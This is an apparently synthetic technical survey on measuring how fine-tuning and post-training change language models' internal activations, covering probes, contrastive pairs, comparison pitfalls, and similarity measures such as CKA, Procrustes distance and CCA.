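# Measuring how fine-tuning and post-training change a model's internal representations

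## Representations, concepts and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the model into an assistant, a reasoning system or a specialist tool. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower set of data. Throughout these stages, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

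Further training changes both a model's answers and the numbers the network computes to produce them. Researchers measure the internal change by running the same inputs through an earlier checkpoint, called the reference model, and a later one, called the tuned model, and comparing the numbers each computes internally. The measured difference is called the representation change.

### One prompt through a transformer

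Most current language models are transformers. Given a prompt such as "The capital of France is", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, and the smaller open models that researchers mostly study have a few dozen. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path of each token's vector as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

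Each layer makes two additions. Its attention step brings in information from the token itself and those before it, so the vector at "is" can take something from "France" and "capital", though no token can draw on a later one. Its feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$ as $x_i^l$ and give the two updates as

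$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}),$$

where $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stacks the vectors of all tokens up to $i$. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final token by an "unembedding" matrix. That yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should come out near the top.

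The vector $x_i^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token $i$. If each of the example's five words is one token, a 32-layer model produces 160 activations for it, and anyone comparing two checkpoints has to choose which ones to compare. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then asks a question about it, information from the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. Training can therefore change the activations at the question while barely changing those at the text.

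### Direction, region, feature

Because activations are unlabeled, a researcher who claims that a model represents a concept needs inputs that show the concept, inputs that do not, and a rule for telling the two apart by their activations. Researchers currently base that rule on a direction, a region or a learned feature.

Concepts are most commonly represented as directions. The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples: $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. A new activation's score for the concept is how far it lies along $v$. A linear probe also scores activations with a weighted sum of their entries, but it is a simple classifier that learns the weights instead of taking them from the difference in averages. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions to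 sliders, with each activation set to some value on thousands of them at once. The idea goes back at least to the word vectors of 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman".

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) represents a concept as a region of activations. The region is a cone fitted around the mean direction of the concept's positive examples and cut off at their smallest and largest vector lengths. These regions contained 94 per cent of held-out examples on average, but this alone is weak evidence of a good fit, because a big enough region contains everything. On a balanced mix of examples with and without the concept, the share of examples inside the region that had the concept was 0.79 for word-based concepts in one small language model, but only 0.50 to 0.55 for visual concepts, which is barely better than chance.

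Learned features are found without naming a concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. These are candidate features, which people interpret by looking at which inputs activate each one. The method is motivated by the superposition hypothesis. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that models hold more features than their activations have dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. It also cites growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear methods.

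The choice affects which changes a measurement can detect. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on school mathematics and followed 18 concepts. For "minute" as a unit of time, the cone's span at one late layer fell from 0.711 to 0.594, while its axis stayed comparatively stable. Comparing axes alone would have missed most of this narrowing. But the span is the distance to the farthest example, so one outlier can change it.

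### How far the direction view holds

Much of the work on comparing checkpoints assumes that features are directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are.

The weak version has a lot of support. Linear probes recover the latitude and longitude of places and the sentiment of film reviews. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up made the model write more about the bridge. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews evidence for a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements across topics, and for concepts related to trustworthiness that become linearly separable early in pretraining. If this early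 separation is typical, the reference model already represents many concepts of interest, and the tuned model's representations can be compared with them.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is false, at least for the models that researchers have examined. Their representations of days of the week and months of the year lie on circles, and those of the numbers used in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. Relations that appear often in the training text, such as country and capital, tend to have a linear form, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, tend not to. Even the old word-vector result was fragile, since one set of vectors solved 75 per cent of analogies on the original kind of test but under 30 per cent on a larger one.

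How the researcher words the concept can decide the outcome. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black disc or white disc" reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes for "my disc or your disc", on the same network, reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation means something definite only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. Their definition says that a concept $y$ is linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ keep the average prediction error within a chosen tolerance:

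$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(W\,\text{emb}^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $\text{emb}^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$, and $\ell$ is the error measure. Comparing checkpoints requires varying the model while keeping the layer, the concept and the data fixed. A direction found in the reference model also has to be checked again in the tuned one.

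*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that, even where a direction exists, an estimate from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up other things that vary alongside the concept. If the false statements in a dataset happen to be longer, for example, the "truth direction" will partly be a length direction. A probe also shows only that the activations contain the information. To support the separate claim that the model uses this information to produce the answer, a researcher has to alter the activation and see whether the output changes to match.

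### What each kind of training optimises

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three methods and illustrates their combined effect with one prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, after pretraining alone, continues with the correct name, followed by rambling dates and fragments of website text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

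Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, it minimises $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which raises the probability of each answer token given the prompt and the tokens before it. According to Lambert, SFT mostly teaches format and the basic ability to follow instructions.

Preference training uses comparisons between better and worse answers, judging each answer as a whole. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model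 from before preference training. Both methods give the model negative examples, which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes its own attempts, the checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody prescribes the steps the model takes to reach an answer. Tang and colleagues used RLVR for their mathematics training, which had 500 problems and gave a reward for the correct answer and a bonus for the right format. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 0.512 to 0.536.

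Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can be used with any of these methods to reduce the number of trainable parameters. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. The model then uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA limits the form of the weight change but does not determine the goal of the training.

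A finished model combines the effects of all its training stages, so separating them requires the intermediate checkpoints. Most developers don't release these. The main exception is the OLMo project, which released weights, training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints with *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and every stage and checkpoint of the model's development with *Olmo 3* (2025).

### Weights, activations and outputs

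Training changes the weights. The weights and the input together determine the activations, and the activations determine the output. A big change in the weights, activations or output doesn't necessarily mean a big change in the other two.

A model's weights and activations can change without changing its output. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjusting every matrix that takes input from it or adds to it, and leave the model's behaviour the same. Nearly every weight would differ, as would nearly every entry of every activation. Whether such a rotation counts as a change of representation depends on the definition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A measure of representation change also has to define which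 representations count as the same.

Real models can also reach similar results with different internal representations. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of bringing models to comparable accuracy on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. One put five worked examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, and the other fine-tuned the model with LoRA. In the first half of Llama 3 8B, the worked examples produced 60 to 70 clusters of activations, most of them made up almost entirely of questions from one subject. The fine-tuned model had fewer than 40, with the subjects more mixed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because the prompts differed too, but it does show that models with similar accuracy can have very different activations.

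Laubrock found the reverse pattern, in which models' answers changed a good deal while the concept stayed readable throughout. The study compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Linear probes for whether negated statements are true performed at or near their ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. Probes also did well at detecting whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, but post-training on average made the models' answers worse. Probing only for the presence of either concept would have shown almost no change. To locate the change on negated statements, Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints in four models. By the middle layers, the change was at the positions after the statement. In lower layers, the statement's own activations also contributed, strongly in one model.

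### Why measure the inside

Developers usually find out what training did by testing the model's outputs, but tests cover only finitely many of the inputs that users might send. Elhage and colleagues observe that developers and users routinely discover capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a model's training. Researchers in this field therefore hope that a change might be visible in the activations before it shows up in any test.

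That claim is weaker than it first sounds, because measuring activations also means choosing a finite set of inputs. The method does give more information per input, with thousands of numbers where a test records one answer, and it needs no labelled answers when the aim is only to compare two checkpoints as wholes. But the rotation shows that activations can change without consequence, and Laubrock's results show that a measurement made in the wrong place can miss a consequential change. Only experiments can settle whether internal change comes first often enough to be useful.

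The first systematic comparisons date from around 2020 and studied BERT, a 2018 Google model with 12 layers in its standard version, which users fine-tuned for one task at a time. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to answer questions about a passage, and to parse grammar. Scores on probes for linguistic properties mostly fell by between half a point and two points, often no more than the variation between repeated runs. The changes were mainly in the top layers for the first two tasks but started around layer 4 or 5 for parsing. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that tuning pushed examples with different labels apart while largely keeping the original arrangement of the points. Merchant and colleagues called fine-tuning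 a "conservative process", but they studied small supervised fine-tunes, and their conclusion can't be assumed to hold for preference training or RLVR on models many times larger. Their finding about inputs is more relevant today. Activations shifted far more on text from the tuned task than on Wikipedia sentences, so a comparison run on Wikipedia alone would have missed much of the change.

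## Setting up a fair comparison of two checkpoints

The amount of change researchers found in BERT depended on the input text. The result of a comparison also depends on the reference model, the token position, the layer, the centring and scaling of the activations, and the number of inputs. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that both checkpoints need a shared measurement setting, such as paired prompts or fixed probes. If any condition differs between the two models, the measured difference will include its effect as well as the effect of training.

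### The reference model

The reference model determines which training the comparison covers. The difference from a pretrained base model includes all of post-training, while the difference from an instruction-tuned model includes only the training that came afterwards. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from four instruction-tuned models because they wanted to know how training on mathematics or code changes a finished assistant. Starting from base models would have mixed that effect with the much larger changes involved in turning a base model into an assistant.

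Broad comparisons are also harder to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced a method that can often identify the subject of a small fine-tune from the activations alone. The method did no better than its baseline on the base and chat versions of three models, for which the researchers lacked the real training data. This could mean that the trace was absent or that it was harder to detect.

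To study one stage of training, the best reference is the checkpoint saved just before it. Ciaperoni and colleagues give an invented example of a medical model that recommends emergency help in 85 per cent of urgent cases. Fine-tuning on medicine raises this to 90 per cent, and a later change to the prompt cuts it to 20 per cent. Comparing only the first and last versions would show a fall of 65 points and miss the improvement from fine-tuning.

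The previous release is the natural reference for measuring what an update changed. But small changes can add up over several releases without any one comparison looking large, so an older, fixed reference is also useful. If a new release comes from a new pretraining run, its activations can't be compared directly with those of earlier releases.

### The same text, in the same format

When both models read identical text, subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels out much of what they have in common. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does this at the same layer in both models and averages the differences over many prompts.

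The alternative is to let each model write its own answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) collects one answer from each model to each of 1,000 user prompts and compares the texts. This works well for comparing outputs, but it confounds a comparison of activations because the models process different text. Even two copies of the same model would appear to differ if random sampling gave them different answers. Still, a model's own answers produce the activations that occur in use. To study those activations on matched text, a researcher can have the tuned model write the answers, feed them to both models, and then repeat the comparison with answers from the reference model.

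Identical prompts can still reach the models in different formats. Developers wrap a user's message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Base models come without one, so researchers often give them plain text and give the tuned model the template. The measured difference then includes the effect of the template:

$$M_{\text{naive}} = h_{\text{tuned}}(x_{\text{chat}}) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{raw}}), \qquad M_{\text{template}} = h_{\text{tuned}}(x_{\text{chat}}) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{chat}}).$$

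Here $h$ is the activation, and only $M_{\text{template}}$ compares activations from matching prompt formats. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) computed both differences for the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, using 200 harmful requests. The study then measured the effective rank, the number of directions that account for 95 per cent of the difference. Matching the formats reduced it from about 46 to 12 for Llama 3.1 8B, from about 34 to 17 for Gemma 2 9B, and from about 34 to 16 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Llama, a researcher using mismatched formats would overestimate the number of directions changed by post-training nearly fourfold.

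Matching the format did not isolate the change related to refusal, because most of the shift was common to harmful and harmless inputs. The main direction of the matched difference had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the tuned model's refusal direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When Nakamura subtracted the average shift on 200 harmless questions, the similarity rose to 0.50 for Qwen, 0.77 for Llama and 0.86 for Gemma. Subtracting a control is sensible, but part of this rise comes from the subtraction itself, since both directions now contrast harmful with harmless inputs in the tuned model. The higher similarity is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the subtraction isolated the change related to refusal.

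Plain text for both models would also match the formats, but it would test the tuned model under conditions it wasn't trained for. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed the template tokens that follow the user's message, and Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 per cent. The template can also carry evidence of what training did. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that each had a secret word trained into them to test a tool that describes activation differences in words. The tool identified the secret word for most of the models, and the template and system-prompt tokens were the most informative. These results favour giving the template to both models. The base model then receives markers it wasn't trained to use, which is another reason to subtract a control.

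### Building contrastive pairs

A contrastive pair is two inputs that differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. A pair for refusal could be "Write instructions for breaking into my neighbour's house while they are away" and "Write instructions for looking after my neighbour's house while they are away". Only two words differ, and the requests have the same length and grammar.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, shows up in the answer, so the two texts in a pair have the same question but different answers. After "I'm sure the Sun goes round the Earth. Do you agree?", the sycophantic answer is "Yes, I agree" and the other is "No, I don't agree". If all the pairs were like this, sycophancy couldn't be told apart from the word "yes". Half the questions should therefore end with "Am I wrong?", so that the sycophantic answer starts with "no". Some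 true claims are also needed, because agreeing with them isn't sycophantic. If agreement with true claims scores as high as agreement with false ones, the direction represents agreement in general.

Any concept can be confounded with wording or length in this way, for instance when the harmful inputs are commands and the harmless ones are questions. The result may not look suspicious. Nakamura found that contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English against French or questions against statements, also gave differences concentrated in few directions, with only about two to three times the effective rank of the safety contrast. Nakamura's data may have a milder form of this confound, since the harmful inputs were requests and the harmless ones were factual questions. A simple test is to try to tell the two groups apart by length or word counts alone. If that works on new examples, the activations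 can separate the groups without representing the concept.

For refusal, researchers also need to check whether the model actually refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) estimates this from the probabilities of the first answer token, then discards harmful requests the model is likely to answer and harmless ones it is likely to refuse. When comparing checkpoints, researchers should filter once, using the reference model, and keep the same inputs for both. Filtering again with the tuned model would discard the harmful requests it had stopped refusing, which are the evidence they need.

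### Matching the context

A concept doesn't have one fixed activation. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how its surroundings move it. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and in five others that drew attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or related knowledge. For each word $w$ and context $\tau$, they computed the displacement

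$$\phi(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0),$$

where $r$ is the word's activation and $\tau_0$ is the neutral sentence. They studied 23 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Each word moved in its own direction and by its own amount. The largest component accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance in the displacements, and a typical displacement pointed roughly 40 to 50 degrees away from the average one. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones, though most of these correlations were modest. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) studied lists of example words and found that, as a list grows, its effect on a word often settles into a direction specific to the concept.

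Contexts, including the number of examples in the prompt, therefore have to match between the two checkpoints and between the two sides of each contrastive pair. Subtracting an average shift afterwards can't fully repair a mismatch, because it removes only the part that all inputs share. The same limit applies to Nakamura's control. Training may also change how a model responds to a given context, and matched contexts keep this real representation change in the measurement. Using several contexts shows whether a result depends on one of them.

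### Token position

Many studies, including those by Nakamura and by Elcock and colleagues, record the activation at the last token of the input. Attention lets that token draw on everything before it, and using a single token gives one activation per input. For a sycophancy pair, the input includes the continuation, so the last token is part of the answer.

Zhao and colleagues showed that measuring a few tokens earlier or later can change which concept is measured. They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template that follows it. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the researchers looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, these exceptions mostly grouped with other requests of the same harmfulness. At the end of the template, they grouped with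 other requests that got the same response. If training made a model stop refusing but left its representation of harm intact, a measurement at the end of the instruction could miss the change.

Averaging over all tokens avoids relying on a single position and suits broad properties such as language or style. But it can dilute a concept that is present at only a few tokens, especially in longer texts. Answer tokens are better when the concept concerns how the model responds, provided both models read the same answer.

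### Layer

Hu and colleagues fixed their layers in advance, at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of each model's depth. This prevents choosing layers for their favourable results, but it may miss the layer where a concept is clearest. Averaging over layers can also hide large differences between them. Nakamura's similarity of 0.50 for Qwen is an average over layers, and the similarity at the best layer was 0.80.

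Elcock and colleagues instead chose, for each concept and model, the layer where positive and negative examples were easiest to separate. This can introduce bias, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. Suppose a concept's true separation is 1.0 at all 32 layers of both models, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest value in the reference model will average about 1.10. At the same layer, the tuned model will still average 1.0, so the concept's separation will seem to have shrunk by 9 per cent when nothing has changed. Choosing the tuned model's best layer would make it seem to have grown. In practice the errors are correlated, which reduces the bias.

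Choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring on another removes this bias. Elcock and colleagues chose the layer on a held-out set. A drop at the chosen layer could still mean that the concept is now clearest at a different layer. Plotting the result at every layer would show this.

### Centring, scaling and the number of inputs

When Nakamura centred the matched differences by subtracting their average, the effective rank rose from between 12 and 17 to between 76 and 80. Before centring, one shift common to all the inputs dominated the effective rank. After centring, the effective rank reflected only how the change varied from input to input. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, so researchers have to state which one they report. Centring the positive and negative examples separately would be a mistake because it would remove the difference that defines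 the concept.

Scaling matters because training can change the overall size of activations. If every activation grows by 10 per cent, so does the distance between a concept's positive and negative averages, even though the concept stands out no more than before. Dividing by a typical activation length corrects this. Hu and colleagues similarly divided each displacement by the length of the word's activation in the neutral sentence. Overall growth may itself be of interest, so it's safest to report the unscaled distance too.

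The number of inputs matters because activations have so many dimensions. Nakamura used 200 harmful inputs for models with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. With fewer inputs than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative. Many similarity scores are also too high in small samples, so Hu and colleagues used a corrected version.

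Repeating the measurement with fewer inputs shows whether the original number of inputs was enough. At a middle layer of Llama, Nakamura found an effective rank of 9 with 50 inputs, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200, which suggests that it had nearly levelled off. That check used uncentred differences. The centred values of 76 to 80 are less certain, since 200 inputs can't give a centred rank above 199.

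### Shared coordinates

Subtracting one model's activations from another's assumes that each entry of the activation vector plays the same role in both. This usually holds well enough for a tuned model and its direct reference, because fine-tuning starts from the reference's weights. *Gemma Scope* (2024) used sparse autoencoders trained on a base model to reconstruct the activations of its instruction-tuned version. The reconstructions harmed the tuned model's predictions almost as little as those from autoencoders trained on the tuned model itself.

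*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) compared a base model's direction for backtracking with that of its reasoning-tuned version. Backtracking is when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The base model's direction induced backtracking in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own, although the two directions were about 42 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.74). Larger models may need more care, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that its tool still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was built for, with noticeable degradation only in the largest model.

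Models from separate training runs do not share the same coordinates for their activations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy of Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and applied it to copies trained from different random starting points. At most layers, the reconstructions were worse than simply predicting the average activation. After McCann rotated the other copies' activations to match the first copy's, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of their variance. A rotation also removed much of the mismatch between the checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single pretraining run. Nobody yet knows whether a rotation works as well for large models trained separately.

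Fitting such a rotation requires anchors, which are inputs that both models process, so that each activation in one model has a known partner in the other. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) gives the standard procedure, though it uses it to align languages within one model. Let $A$ and $B$ hold the centred activations of the tuned and reference models, with one anchor per row. The best rotation minimises the remaining distance,

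$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert AR - B \rVert_F ,$$

and has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of $A^\top B$ is $U \Sigma V^\top$, then $R = UV^\top$. (Strictly, $R$ may also include a reflection.)

A rotation leaves every distance and angle within a model unchanged, so it can't alter how far apart a concept's two groups are. More flexible maps can change that distance. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that such maps brought separately trained models' activations closer together than a rotation did, but weren't guaranteed to preserve angles. In a comparison of checkpoints, a more flexible map could remove the change the researcher wants to measure.

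*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) points out that a fitted rotation is reliable only along directions that the anchors cover, and 200 centred anchors cover at most 199. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) used 26,074 inputs for a space of 5,120 dimensions. The anchors should also leave out the concept under study, or the fit may turn the tuned model's concept direction back towards the old one and hide the change. *Double Trouble* (2026) tests its fitted maps only on concepts that it didn't use for fitting.

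For a tuned model and its direct reference, the direct comparison should come first, with a rotation as a check. If the rotation also brings the two models' representations of unrelated, held-out text much closer together, the coordinates have drifted and the direct comparison is unreliable.

### Checklist

1. Name both checkpoints and the training that separates them.
2. Compare the reference model with itself. The result should be almost zero, as in *MENTIS* (2026), where it was below $10^{-4}$.
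3. Give both models the same text, template, system prompt and number of examples.
4. Check that length and word counts can't separate the positive and negative inputs, and use one filtered set for both models.
5. Include control inputs without the concept, and repeat the measurement in several contexts and wordings.
6. Choose the token position to suit the concept before looking at the results.
7. Fix the layers in advance or choose them on separate examples, and show the results for all layers.
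8. State how the activations were centred and scaled.
9. Repeat the measurement with half the inputs, and test any classifier on new ones.
10. Use anchors to check for shared coordinates, and always do so when the models come from separate pretraining runs.

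## Measuring change in the whole representation

Running both checkpoints on the same inputs produces two tables for each layer. Let $X$ hold the reference model's activations and $Y$ the tuned model's, with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of the $d$ entries in an activation. Measures of the whole representation condense the two tables into one score. They require no labels and no choice of concept, so they are a natural first step. Different measures can give very different scores for the same two models, because each is insensitive to different changes.

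### Four prompts

A layer with only two entries is enough to show the disagreement. Suppose that four prompts have these activations, and that a concept, say harmfulness, is present in prompts 1 and 3:

| Prompt | Concept | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | (5, 0.5) | (5, 0.5) |
| 2 | absent | (5, −0.5) | (5, −0.5) |
| 3 | present | (−5, 0.5) | (−5, −0.5) |
| 4 | absent | (−5, −0.5) | (−5, 0.5) |

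Training leaves the first coordinate, which might separate English prompts from French ones, unchanged and alters the second only for prompts 3 and 4. In the reference model, the average activation is (0, 0.5) for prompts with the concept and (0, −0.5) for those without it, a separation of 1. In the tuned model, both averages are (0, 0), so the separation is 0 and the concept no longer has a direction. No linear probe can now classify all four prompts correctly, but a nonlinear classifier could still recover the concept because the four activations remain distinct.

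### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, and its linear version has become the most common choice. The calculation starts by centring every column of $X$ and $Y$. It then takes the dot product of every pair of inputs within each model, which gives two $n$ by $n$ tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. CKA is the cosine similarity between these tables, treated as two long vectors:

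$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the two sets of activations are identical except for a rotation and a change of overall size.

In the example, the columns already average zero. Both $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In $Y^\top X$, the first coordinates contribute $4 \times 25 = 100$, the second coordinates contribute $0.25 + 0.25 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0$, and the cross terms also cancel. The numerator is therefore $100^2 = 10{,}000$. Each norm in the denominator is $\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}$, so their product is 10,001. CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, even though the concept's separation has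 fallen to zero.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They took a dataset's principal components, the directions along which it varies, ordered from most variance to least. They then replaced the values along component $k$ with noise of the same variance. If $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along component $i$, then

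$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Because variance is squared in CKA, a direction with 100 times the variance of another has 10,000 times the weight, as with the two coordinates in the example. A concept in a low-variance direction can therefore disappear with almost no effect on CKA.

CKA scores also bunch up near 1. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that if the centred table of dot products changes by a relative amount $\varepsilon$, then $1-\text{CKA}\le 2\varepsilon^2$. A 10 per cent change in the table can therefore lower CKA by at most 0.02. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a similar squared relationship for small changes to the activations themselves. Taking the arccosine turns the score into an angle, which spreads out the high values, so 0.99 becomes 8.1 degrees and 0.9999 becomes 0.8 degrees. The order of the scores stays the same, but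 a reader is less likely to mistake 0.99 for no change.

CKA takes little compute. The two versions of the formula give the same answer, so a researcher can use $n$ by $n$ or $d$ by $d$ tables, whichever are smaller. Storage can be a bigger problem. For 10,000 inputs and 4,096 entries per activation, one layer takes about 160 megabytes at 32-bit precision, and 32 layers take about 5 gigabytes per model. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) estimates CKA from small batches, so the activations don't all have to be in memory at once.

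A CKA value should also be reported with the version of CKA used. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) compared versions that differed in the kernel (the function that scores how alike two inputs are), the estimator and the form of the final score, and found that they gave different values on the same ten pairs of synthetic datasets. Versions also differ in how many inputs they need. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions gave stable values with 10,000 images, but one that emphasised small distances needed 30,000.

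### Procrustes distance

The previous section used the best-fitting rotation to check whether two models share coordinates. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after that rotation. With centred activations, its square is

$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert YR-X\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers often divide each table by its norm first, which removes any difference in overall size and puts the squared distance between 0 and 2. The main cost is one singular value decomposition per layer. This takes longer than CKA but is still practical for a few thousand dimensions.

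In the example, the squared distance is $101 + 101 - 200 = 2$, or $2/101 \approx 0.020$ after normalisation. This still looks small, but the lost direction affects it far more than it affects CKA. Cloos and colleagues show that the corresponding similarity score depends on the variance of a scrambled component, whereas CKA depends on the variance squared. Here that score is 100/101. Expressed as angles, the change is 8.1 degrees by Procrustes and 0.8 degrees by CKA.

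### Canonical correlation

Before CKA, researchers mostly used measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the entries in each model's representation such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of dimensions. For two models of the same width $d$, the simplest score is the average of these correlations, $\bar\rho=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i\rho_i$.

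In the example the correlations are 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5. CCA detects the lost concept because it gives every direction equal weight. The score would also be 0.5 if the second coordinate were tiny random noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) puts the two measures in a common form in which CKA resembles CCA weighted by variance.

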